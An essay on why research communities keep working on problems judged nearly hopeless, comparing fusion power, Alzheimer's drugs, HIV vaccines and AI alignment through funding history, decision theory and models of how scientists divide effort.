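# How research communities keep working on problems judged nearly hopeless

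## What it means for a research problem to be judged nearly hopeless

Some research problems stay unsolved for so long that most people who know them well stop expecting a solution, but work on them continues. Thousands of able scientists and engineers have spent their careers on fusion power, drugs for Alzheimer's disease or a vaccine against HIV, while many of their colleagues, and some of the researchers themselves, expected the work to fail. A more recent example is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of the first organisations to study alignment now thinks the attempt is very unlikely to succeed in time.

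In April 2008, the British newspaper The Independent (2008) asked leading AIDS researchers what they expected after a promising HIV vaccine from the drug company Merck had failed in a human trial the previous September. Of those who answered each question, 22 out of 32 did not expect a vaccine within ten years, and 30 out of 36 wanted the research to change direction. Yet 30 out of 34 rejected the idea that the money would be better spent on education and prevention. Only about forty people replied, and some complained that the questions were too binary, so the exact proportions mean little. But a researcher can expect ten more years without a vaccine and still think the search is worth funding, because calling a problem hopeless can mean several different things.

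### Four fields

Fusion researchers want to generate electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join, as they do in the Sun. National programmes began around 1950. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, an MIT nuclear engineer who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, published a broad attack on the fusion programme's direction. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) quotes it at length, including this line: "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, only one machine had achieved net fusion energy, meaning more energy from fusion than went into heating the fuel. The post was written for a company that hopes to build the next such machine.

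Alzheimer's researchers want a drug that stops or slows the disease rather than only easing its symptoms, as older medicines do. Alois Alzheimer described the plaques in the brain in 1906, but drug developers had no strong genetic lead until the 1990s, when geneticists traced rare inherited forms of the disease to genes involved in making amyloid-beta, the protein fragment in those plaques (Yassine, 2026, *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*). More than 99 percent of experimental drugs failed in trials between 2000 and 2020, and for decades doctors commonly called the disease untreatable. That has begun to change since two drugs were shown to slow early Alzheimer's modestly (Cassella, 2026, *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*).

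Work on an HIV vaccine started soon after scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s. The Independent's *Is it time to give up the search for an Aids vaccine?* reported that a substantial minority of respondents in a 2008 poll thought a vaccine might never come. A month earlier, Michael Weinstein, president of the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, a care provider in Los Angeles, said that 25 years of work had brought no progress and asked the US government to suspend funding for it.

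Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. These more capable systems pose most of the difficulty, because people may be unable to check their work or correct them once their aims have gone wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity, was founded in 2000 to speed up AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think that assumption completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In January 2024 it announced that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. By that December, MIRI (2024) was warning on its website that such a catastrophe would remain extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. Many alignment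 researchers disagree, including some of MIRI's own staff.

A field's perceived odds are the chance of success that people assign to it, whatever the true chance, and they depend a good deal on those people's relation to the field. Stacey complained that in 1999 most scientists in the magnetic fusion programme saw substantial achievement and good prospects, while decision-makers and influential outsiders held views closer to those of a few persistent critics. He was defending his own field, so his account of the critics is not neutral. In alignment, by contrast, some of the bleakest estimates come from people who helped found the field.

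### What "hopeless" can mean

Sometimes "hopeless" means that no solution exists. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about pi that implies nobody can construct, with ruler and compass alone, a square equal in area to a given circle. People who still try are making a mistake, not taking a long shot. A verdict this strong needs a proof or a well-tested law of nature, and nobody has produced a generally accepted one for any of the four fields. HIV researchers have argued about how close their problem comes to being impossible. Samuel McConkey of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland told The Independent that one HIV infection does not protect a person against another, so vaccine designers have no natural immunity to copy. He added that the tetanus vaccine improves on natural immunity, so the lack of a natural model does not rule out a vaccine. Seth Berkley, then head of the International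 AIDS Vaccine Initiative, pointed to people who had been exposed to the virus repeatedly without becoming infected.

More often the judgement is that nobody can solve the problem with the tools now available. Such a judgement can go out of date suddenly, and people close to the subject may get little warning. Bernhard Riemann, who stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, stopped looking for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts", and mathematicians failed to find one for the next century and a half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed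 it the next day. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner the evening before the announcement, where someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was "still several more years" away.

A problem can also be solvable, but not by the time the answer is needed. This is MIRI's main argument about alignment. It doubts that technical work will succeed before someone builds AI smarter than people, unless governments give researchers more time, so it went into policy instead of closing. But someone can easily hold more than one of the four judgements. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also hold that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, which is a claim about tools rather than time.

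Lidsky allowed that fusion physicists might well reach their goal, and that this would be a scientific triumph, but he objected that the resulting power station would be large, complex, expensive and unreliable. Stacey answered him on cost, projecting that by the middle of the twenty-first century fusion electricity would cost about 25 percent more than power from coal, 50 percent more than power from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as power from natural gas. Whether those figures support the programme depends on what a buyer would pay for cleaner power. American utilities had already tried to settle what they would want as customers. In 1994 their research institute convened a panel to write criteria for a practical fusion plant, and *Fusion Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this episode to argue against the programme's favoured design.

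A funder can decide that further research on a problem isn't worth the cost, even if no one calls the problem insoluble. In October 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published an HIV research plan that moves away from basic and clinical science. Collins (2026), in *New US HIV research plan*, writes that the plan could be read to mean that current drugs are good enough and vaccine research is no longer necessary.

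### Fields, approaches and agendas

When the 2008 poll asked when an effective HIV vaccine was likely, Andrew Leigh-Brown of Edinburgh University answered, "Possibly never, with the approaches that are currently being taken." He limited his answer to current approaches, which are distinct from the field as a whole. A field is the people, institutions and money devoted to one problem, such as making an HIV vaccine. An approach is one proposed way to solve the problem, such as removing amyloid from the brain to treat Alzheimer's disease. An agenda is the approach a group follows and the questions it plans to study next.

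An approach can be hopeless while its field is not, because the field may contain other approaches. Suppose a field has five approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the field has about a 41 percent chance of success. If all five depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the field's chance drops to 10 percent, so the number of approaches matters less than how different they are.

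Critics have complained that Alzheimer's research pursues too few approaches. *Alzheimer's, Inc*, a 2021 opinion article in Scientific American, argued that government, foundation and company money had gone disproportionately to amyloid, making one hypothesis too big to fail. Yassine, who is more sympathetic to the amyloid work, also finds it striking how much of the drug industry converged on the same strategy. The pipeline is now wider, with 158 potential therapies in 192 trials, according to Cassella. *A new sort of Alzheimer's drug shows glimmers of promise* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes a trial in which a drug aimed at tau, the other protein that marks the disease, lowered tau in the brain and slowed some memory loss.

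A reader of MIRI's January 2024 announcement raised the same objection about alignment. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader pointed out that late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because nearly all of them believed in absolute rest, and that a field in that position can look stuck when it only has the wrong concepts. This is a fair argument against being certain that alignment is nearly hopeless, but it does not show that better concepts will arrive, or arrive soon enough.

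Abandoning a weak approach has drawbacks too. Lidsky objected to fusion's standard fuel rather than to fusion itself. That fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and its reaction releases neutrons that damage the reactor and make it radioactive. He wanted research on fuels that produce few or no neutrons. Stacey replied that at a given pressure any other fuel yields 50 to 100 times less power, and that the reactor would have to confine its heat 25 to 50 times better. He made a similar case for the tokamak, the ring-shaped magnetic chamber that dominates the field. He said its confinement still had to improve about twentyfold, compared with a thousandfold for its nearest magnetic rival, the stellarator, and a hundred thousandfold or more for several others. Some of that gap must reflect the money and attention the tokamak had already received, so the figures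 cannot show which design would have done best with equal support. The people who wanted to drop the tokamak were often fusion's keenest supporters. *Fusion Research with a Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, urged the US programme to abandon its "dead-end focus" and put more effort into practical fusion power.

A reorientation is a deliberate shift of people and money from one approach to another within a field. Most of the HIV researchers in the poll were asking for one. A single group can also drop its agenda and stay in the field, as MIRI did in 2020, when Soares wrote that the research push it had begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

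### Who pays, and what a long shot costs a scientist

Project grants fund much academic research. A scientist proposes a few years of work, other scientists score the proposal, and the agency funds those that rank above a cut-off called the payline. At a meeting on HIV vaccines in March 2008, researchers asked Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute convened it, to raise the payline so that new people could enter the field. Grant reported in *HIV vaccines* that Fauci said he would gladly raise it to the 20th percentile, but that without new money it would fall to 4 percent the following year. Because grants last several years, funding more proposals in one year leaves less money for later applicants.

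Governments also run programmes, in which officials choose a goal and pay laboratories to pursue it over many years. By 1999, ITER, an international tokamak project, had taken about 1,500 person-years of design work and $800 million of supporting research. A programme can outlast any single grant, but it depends on decisions made outside the laboratory. Hull (2026) reports in *Global Health Watch* that in October 2026 the NIH told its HIV trial networks to hold off launching studies that would not finish by 30 November 2027, when the networks' current funding runs out.

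Companies will fund an unlikely project if the potential reward is large enough, as they are now doing with fusion. According to The Straits Times' *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (2026), American fusion start-ups have more than $8 billion in funding, and Microsoft and Google have signed contracts to buy fusion power that nobody can yet generate. Philanthropists need neither a profit nor a panel's approval, so they can quickly take up an unfashionable problem or drop it.

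Research grants and hiring do not suit a problem that may take forty years. A scientist has to renew a grant every few years and win a permanent post within perhaps ten, and the panels that decide both look for publications. Many researchers keep their careers going with an interim measure, a number that can improve before anyone solves the problem, such as the fusion power a machine produces or the antibodies a trial vaccine raises. Without one, a decade on an approach that fails may leave a researcher with specialised skills and little to show a committee. Working against the favoured approach adds to the career risk. Scientific American's article claimed that the Alzheimer's field had marginalised people who questioned amyloid, though it was a polemic and gave no career data. Speakers at the 2008 meeting wanted young investigators with new ideas, but the risk is greatest for them because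 they usually have neither a secure post nor a reputation to fall back on.

### What the evidence can show

Economists and philosophers can work out when persistence makes sense for given odds, resources and rewards, but their models cannot determine those odds. Histories show in detail who moved money or changed course, and when, but with only three long histories, each full of wars, elections and personalities, it is hard to tell which cause mattered. A record of past verdicts can show how often the pessimists were right, provided the predictions are collected by someone who doesn't know how they turned out. Grant and career records cover thousands of people and show who enters a field and who leaves after a failure, but seldom why. Experiments can isolate a cause of giving up, but usually in tasks that last minutes and require little of the participants. Surveys reach real researchers,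 but only those still in the field. Lidsky left fusion in the early 1980s, so a later survey of fusion scientists would have missed one of the field's best-informed pessimists.

That last problem is a form of survivorship bias, the error of learning only from what lasted. Suppose experts judged a hundred fields nearly hopeless. Eighty closed within a decade, leaving few papers and no written histories, and five of the remaining twenty eventually succeeded. Anyone who studied only those twenty would put the success rate at 25 percent, when it was 5. Advice about morale can be wrong for the same reason. If all twenty surviving fields celebrated their interim measures, that might have helped them survive, but the eighty that closed might have celebrated just as much.

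Selection can also work in the other direction. A list of famous unsolved problems leaves out solved ones, as the Riemann hypothesis dropped off such lists in November 2026, so a reader could easily conclude that the pessimists are always right. Fusion, Alzheimer's drugs and HIV vaccines all remain on the list after decades of funding, and lessons from them may not apply to a field as young as alignment.

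## Theories of why a community persists and when it should

A field that will probably fail can still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. The usual test is expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the benefit. A 10 percent chance of a result worth $100 billion has an expected value of $10 billion, so a programme that costs $2 billion looks worth funding, even though nine in ten such programmes would produce nothing.

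That sum covers the whole field, but a scientist deciding whether to join needs to know how much she would raise the chance of success. Suppose that when n people work on approach A, it succeeds with probability 0.10(1 − e^(−n/20)). This probability climbs quickly at first, then levels off just below a ceiling of 10 percent. The first researcher adds about 0.49 percentage points and the hundredth about 0.0035, or roughly one chance in 29,000. If success is worth $100 billion, the first researcher's work has an expected value of $488 million and the hundredth's about $3.5 million. If a research career costs $10 million, laboratory included, the hundredth person isn't worth hiring for A. But the same person could open up a second approach, B, which follows the same curve with a ceiling of 4 percent. That would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.18 points, which is worth $176 million.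 A field can therefore have too many people on one approach and far too few on another.

### When the chance is tiny

Critics of expected value object that it can justify anything. Suppose an applicant asks a funder to support a project with one chance in a trillion of saving a quadrillion lives. The expected value is a thousand lives, more than most charities can expect to save. If the funder replies that the chance is really a thousand times smaller, the applicant can claim that the benefit is a thousand times larger. Pascal's argument for believing in God works the same way, since an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake at any odds above zero. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning, however extreme its conclusions, "fanaticism".

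One way to avoid the fanatical conclusion is to ignore any chance below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how the work is divided. If a thousand people each add a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 implies that none of them should take part, even though together they would add a 5 percent chance. A cut-off makes more sense for a whole effort than for one person's share of it. Another option is to cap the benefit, so that beyond some point saving extra lives adds almost nothing. A project's promoter can then no longer win the argument by raising the stakes, but disasters of very different sizes count as almost equally bad. Some philosophers accept the fanatical conclusion because they think the rules that avoid it have worse consequences.

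A more practical reply is to distrust the estimates. Nobody has the data to tell one chance in a million from one in a billion, and a funder who ranks projects by estimated expected value will tend to pick the ones whose promoters exaggerated most. The funder should mark down bold estimates, especially those with little evidence behind them.

These arguments barely weaken the case for acting on a 4 or 10 percent chance. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. In alignment, MIRI thinks a catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments act. The small probability is the chance that more research would prevent it. Nobody knows that probability, so the advice to lower bold estimates applies to it.

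### Spreading researchers over approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by building models by guesswork, so each rationally chooses crystallography. But only guesswork would have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem." Although each chose sensibly, the group made no allowance for the possibility that crystallography would fail.

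Approaches A and B show how much such an allowance is worth. Suppose the field has 100 researchers and the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

| Researchers on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 / 0 | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9% |
| 60 / 40 | 9.5% | 3.5% | 12.6% |
| 79 / 21 | 9.8% | 2.6% | 12.2% |

Moving 40 people to B, the worse approach, lowers A's chance of success by less than half a percentage point, because A was already close to its ceiling, and gives B most of its maximum chance. The best split is near 60 to 40. Kitcher derived a formula for curves of this shape, which assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, and it puts 59 people on A. The gain depends on the size of the field. With fewer than about twenty researchers, the best plan puts no one on B, so a small field that follows one approach isn't necessarily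 making a mistake.

Most fields have no one in charge, so Kitcher asked whether personal ambition could lead researchers to divide themselves between approaches as a planner would divide them. Suppose 100 researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. If all of them work on approach A, each has a 0.1 percent chance. The first to switch to approach B would have almost a 0.2 percent chance, so people switch until nobody can gain by moving. At that point 79 work on A and 21 on B, and each has about a 0.12 percent chance. The field's chance of success is then 12.2 percent, and the gain over having everyone on A is about four fifths of what a perfect planner could have achieved. Too many people still work on A because each additional researcher there adds little to its chance of success but gets an equal chance at the prize,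 mostly by reducing colleagues' chances.

Ambition works less well when an approach achieves almost nothing without a critical mass. Kitcher used an S-shaped curve for such cases. If the two ceilings stay the same but each approach follows this curve and needs 25 people to reach its ceiling, a lone defector from A would swap a 0.1 percent chance of the prize for about 0.02 percent, so nobody leaves. Ten people who moved together would each have a 0.14 percent chance. Kitcher concluded that science benefits from "a certain amount of local autocracy", meaning laboratory heads who can take their students with them. A change of direction may therefore need a few large groups to move at once, even if many individuals already favour it.

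In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and little or none to a rival who worked just as hard and finished a month later. He argued that this custom suits problems where a second success adds little benefit to society. Because researchers weigh each approach's odds against the credit they could expect from it, they don't all crowd into the most promising one.

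In practice, the first to publish does not get all the credit. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study in which Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017 to be the first to determine a molecular structure. The losers' papers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. If losers still get that much credit, researchers have less reason to avoid a crowded approach. Rubin and Schneider (2021) add, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, that credit comes from individual scientists rather than a central body, and that they give it to whichever discoverer they have heard of. This favours well-connected scientists and can move the division of labour away from the best one.

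Competition can also damage the evidence everyone relies on. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan ran a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, and found that rewards for being first led scientists to run smaller, less reliable studies. Rewarding second results as well reduced the harm, but it would also weaken the incentive Strevens described. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, modelled researchers who trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed, and found that those who maximise credit do not form particularly effective communities.

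Kitcher's and Strevens's models fit best when research has a goal that everyone would recognise as reached, such as finding the structure of DNA. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, think most research is different, because one group's result leads to the next group's question. They simulated scientists exploring a landscape of possible approaches, some more fruitful than others. Followers, who move towards what others have already found, did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. Mavericks, who avoid approaches that others have tried, did far better than either, and adding a few mavericks made the followers more productive too. A working fusion plant or an effective HIV vaccine is a recognisable goal, but Weisberg and Muldoon's model better fits most of the work towards it.

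Credit for success also cannot explain why anyone enters a nearly hopeless field. In the example above, each researcher has about one chance in 800 of winning the prize, and an easier field offers better odds. Kitcher took the size of the workforce as fixed and noted that the same question arises between fields, where the difficulty of retraining makes it hard to switch. People must have reasons other than the final prize to stay in the field, such as a salary, publications about interim measures, or a belief that the work matters.

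### Giving up too early

The chemists in Kitcher's model know each approach's odds of success, whereas real researchers have to learn them, often only while somebody is working on the approach. If everyone abandons a good approach after some bad luck, nobody produces the new evidence that would correct the mistake.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in papers of 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. Each doctor prescribes the drug she believes is better, then revises that belief using her own patients' results and those of the colleagues she hears from. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who each heard from only two others took longer to agree than doctors who all saw one another's results, but they settled on the worse drug less often, because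 an unlucky run of results reached only a few people at a time.

Strong initial beliefs protected the groups in much the same way, because stubborn doctors kept prescribing a drug through a run of poor results, long enough for better evidence to accumulate. But when stubborn doctors also heard from few colleagues, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", a range of approaches that lasts for a while and then gives way to agreement.

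His case for limiting communication has not held up well. In the original simulations the two drugs worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the advantage of limited communication fell below two percentage points once the better drug worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. With the original success rates and 100 doctors, full communication led to the right drug in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Limited communication led to it in 100 percent of runs but took 1,977 rounds. The advantage remained only with few researchers, little data and hardly any difference between the options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers share all their data and either require more of it before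 dropping an approach or keep some people exploring both.

Later research has also cast doubt on Zollman's historical example. Bacteria are the main cause of stomach ulcers, and the usual story is that doctors abandoned this idea after a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people in 1954 and found none. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail. By then earlier bacterial theories had failed to replicate, surgeons had found an operation that reduced stomach acid, and many doctors blamed stress. Almost nobody was pursuing the bacterial theory, so Palmer's study can hardly have caused doctors to abandon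 it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of a community misled by sharing results too widely.

The need for transient diversity has more support than Zollman's advice about communication. Rosenstock and colleagues found this need in all the models they examined, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the known ways to improve a group's solutions work by making the diversity last longer. Nearly hopeless fields also look like the hard cases in these simulations, because they have few large trials and their approaches are difficult to rank when almost all of them fail. In such fields, there is good reason for a few people to keep working on an approach that most have abandoned.

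Kitcher gives two historical examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. In the 1790s, Joseph Priestley and a handful of other chemists kept defending the mistaken theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher thinks both minorities served science, because nobody at the time could be sure whether they were right.

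### What a failed trial should change

How quickly such a minority should shrink depends on how much each failure reveals. Suppose researchers give an approach a 20 percent chance of being workable. A workable approach passes any one trial with probability 0.25, since the particular drug or dose may be wrong, and an unworkable one never passes. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the approach is workable after k failures is

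0.2 × 0.75^k ÷ (0.2 × 0.75^k + 0.8).

One failure lowers the chance from 20 percent to 15.8 percent, too small a drop to cause alarm. Five failures lower it to 5.6 percent, and ten to 1.4 percent. People who start from different estimates can reasonably disagree for a long time. Someone who began at 50 percent would still be at 19 percent after five failures, and would need ten to reach the level that someone who began at 20 percent reached after five.

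After a failure, supporters of an approach often say that the trial was badly designed. If they are right, the failure should count for less. Suppose each trial has an even chance of having a flaw that would make even a workable approach fail. How much confidence in the approach should remain after several failures depends on whether each trial has its own chance of a flaw or a single flaw would affect them all.

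| Failures | All trials sound | Separate flaws | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.6% | 11.4% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 6.2% | 11.7% |

If the trials share a flaw, researchers learn very little from the second five failures, which mostly repeat the first five. Similarly, *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that scientists may believe they are confirming one another's findings when their studies agree only because they rely on the same techniques, assumptions, data and people.

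With a shared flaw, the approach still has a 13.4 percent chance of being workable after five failures, but one more trial of the same design has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing, compared with 1.4 percent if all the trials had been sound. Supporters who blame the design therefore have a good argument for running a different trial but a poor one for repeating the old one. If they called a trial decisive before the result and flawed afterwards, outsiders should give their explanation little weight. Both sides can avoid this problem by writing down beforehand what they would conclude from a failure.

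Even after a large fall in confidence, whether researchers should leave depends on where else they could go. Suppose they can switch to an untried approach whose trials cost the same and are just as likely to pass if the approach is workable. If the new approach has a 10 percent chance of being workable, they should switch after three failures of the old one. If it has only a 2 percent chance, they should switch after nine. Switching also has drawbacks, which economists can measure from career records, and these justify staying somewhat longer. What the field has already spent doesn't affect the calculation. In laboratory experiments, though, people often put more into a failing course of action because they have already put in a lot, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

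In practice nobody knows the starting 20 percent chance or the 0.25 pass rate. Researchers on a long shot may never have seen a workable approach, so they have to guess how often one would pass. If they guess 0.05 instead of 0.25, five failures lower the chance only from 20 percent to 16 percent, and they can continue for decades without making a logical error.

### Promises

All these calculations take the odds as given, but in a real field many of the estimates come from people asking for money. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Harro van Lente and other sociologists of technology study how such expectations shape research, an area they call the sociology of expectations. In their view, a promise has effects whether or not it comes true. When a group announces that its approach could deliver cheap power within twenty years, for example, funders, students and suppliers plan around it. Van Lente observed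 that a promise that enough people share becomes a requirement. The group now has to deliver, its funders have to show that they spent the money well, and rivals have to join in or explain why they haven't. Anyone who then wants to change approach has to disappoint everyone who planned around the first one.

Fusion has both kinds of commitment. The contracts Microsoft and Google have signed to buy fusion power help the sellers raise money and make them answerable to a customer. In the international ITER project, a member country that came to prefer another kind of reactor would have to persuade its partners as well as its own government.

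Promises can also be useful, because an approach that needs at least 25 people to achieve anything may never start unless someone persuades that many people that it will work. The evidence for the binding effect of promises comes mostly from case studies, and it is hard to tell from these whether a field lasted because of its promises or because it was making progress.

Exaggeration does more harm in a field where researchers compete for credit than in one where a planner assigns them. Suppose the supporters of approach A convince everyone that its ceiling is 30 percent, when it is 10. A planner who believed them would still send about 27 of the 100 researchers to B, and the field's true chance of success would be 12.4 percent, almost as good as the best possible. Competing researchers would all choose A, because even someone working alone on B would seem to have a better chance of the prize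 by switching, and the field's true chance would fall back to 9.9 percent.

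## The history of fusion energy research

The fuel in a fusion reactor must meet three conditions at once. It must be hot, about 100 million degrees for the usual mixture of deuterium and tritium. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. It must also be dense enough for the nuclei to collide often, and it must hold its heat long enough, which physicists measure as the energy confinement time. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa. Magnets hold a thin plasma for seconds, while a laser compresses a fuel pellet so much that less than a billionth of a second is enough.

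Fusion researchers track the triple product of temperature, density and confinement time, which they can measure in machines far too small to run a power station. They also track the fusion power a machine produces and its gain, Q, the ratio of that power to the heating power put in. Rowberg's history for the Congressional Research Service, *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), reports that the fusion power of tokamaks rose nearly a trillionfold in thirty years and that the largest had reached a Q of about 0.6. A working reactor needs a Q of more than 10. These interim measures let researchers show their funders rapid progress for decades, although no machine had generated electricity.

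### Early promises and the tokamak

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 British researchers announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion in a hot plasma. They withdrew the claim in May, because the neutrons they had detected came from a few nuclei that electric fields had accelerated. Unlike the cold fusion claim of 1989, this one came from a leading laboratory in the field, which corrected it within months.

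The retraction did no obvious damage to American funding. The US budget grew from $10.7 million in fiscal year 1957 to $33.1 million in 1960, by Rowberg's figures. It then fell to $22.6 million by 1964, a 38 percent cut after inflation. Energy was cheap at the time, and Congress saw no urgency. Twice in the early 1960s Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, to save money by choosing among its five approaches. The commission refused, saying it was too early to choose. American laboratories did not yet have a tokamak, so a choice made then would have left out the approach that later dominated the field.

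In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had confined a plasma far better than other machines. Many Western scientists doubted the measurements until a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them in 1969. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) calls what followed an "international stampede". Princeton, the leading American laboratory for the rival stellarator design, converted its machine into a tokamak within about a year.

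Few large fields have changed direction so quickly, and fusion did so with almost no new money. The American programme received $130 million in 1969 and $126 million in 1972, in year-2000 dollars. Researchers changed approach because a rival group had a much better result and anyone with the right instrument could check it.

### The oil shock and the 1976 plan

The first large increase in the fusion budget, 32 percent after inflation, was for the fiscal year that began in July 1973, three months before Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States. Members of Congress had been worrying about energy supplies since at least 1971, when officials told them that, with enough money, researchers might show by 1980 that fusion was scientifically feasible. The budget grew faster after the embargo, more than quadrupling in real terms between fiscal years 1974 and 1977 to $815 million in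 2000 dollars, its highest level in the half-century that Rowberg covers.

The Atomic Energy Commission now wanted to know what fusion could deliver and when. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, recalls a meeting between Christmas and New Year at which officials asked for a machine costing no more than $100 million that would demonstrate fusion's potential. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a tokamak that would reach ignition, the point at which fusion reactions keep the plasma hot by themselves, but it would have cost far more. Princeton proposed a machine that aimed only for breakeven, a Q of 1, and would cost much less. The commission chose Princeton's design, so the budget in effect determined the programme's interim goal. The machine became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) and eventually cost more than $300 million, partly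 because of inflation.

In July 1976 the commission's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which included dates and costs. The plan set out five levels of effort, called Logics, each of which would or might lead to a demonstration reactor.

| Level | Planners' description | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
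| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | No date | No total |
| II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, a faster schedule would have cost less in total, because the laboratories would have had fewer years of running costs. But level IV needed $1.3 billion in its most expensive year, compared with less than $0.9 billion for level II. Rowberg thinks high annual sums like these were the main reason officials never adopted an accelerated schedule.

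Fusion's supporters often reproduce a chart based on this plan that labels the lowest level "fusion never", but the planners wrote only that a practical fusion power system "might never be built" if the programme continued at that pace. They also did not promise that the higher levels would succeed. The 1998 date for level III assumed fair results from the tokamaks of the late 1970s. The reactor would run in 1995 in their optimistic case and in 2005 in their pessimistic case. If results were poor, they would stop and reassess before building anything larger. They gave no probabilities for these cases.

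The fusion research plan scheduled formal reviews of tokamaks for 1979, magnetic mirrors (open-ended magnetic bottles) for 1982, and the remaining approaches for 1985. Reviewers would rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, and the plan listed which machine each combination of ratings would justify building next. Few fields have written down so clearly what they would do after a disappointing result.

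In fiscal year 1977, Congress appropriated slightly more than the aggressive programme (level III) required, but the budget then fell behind inflation. The table below gives Rowberg's appropriation figures in 1978 dollars, converted at the inflation rates he used.

| Fiscal year | Level II | Level III | Appropriation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | $303m | $410m | $325m |
| 1981 | $386m | $648m | $298m |
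| 1985 | $415m | $686m | $273m |
| 1990 | $613m | $746m | $173m |
| 1995 | $600m | $1,041m | $168m |

From 1978 to 1998, the year the level III reactor was due to start, Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29 percent of what the planners had asked for.

### From an energy programme to a science programme

In October 1980 President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor. Dean, who had chaired the planning committee in 1976, describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. Carter lost the election a month after the signing. The act authorised the spending, but Congress never appropriated the money.

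Ronald Reagan's administration thought that government should support long-term research and leave near-term development to industry. Its first budget cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million but raised the request for fusion from $396 million to $460 million. For a few years fusion benefited because commercial use was decades away. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 1984 a House committee expressed concern at official statements that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. The budget fell every year from 1985 to 1988. In earlier decades officials and legislators had repeatedly named target dates. Sociologists of expectations point out that such dates become promises that a field has to answer for. Congress stopped mentioning target dates after the late 1980s.

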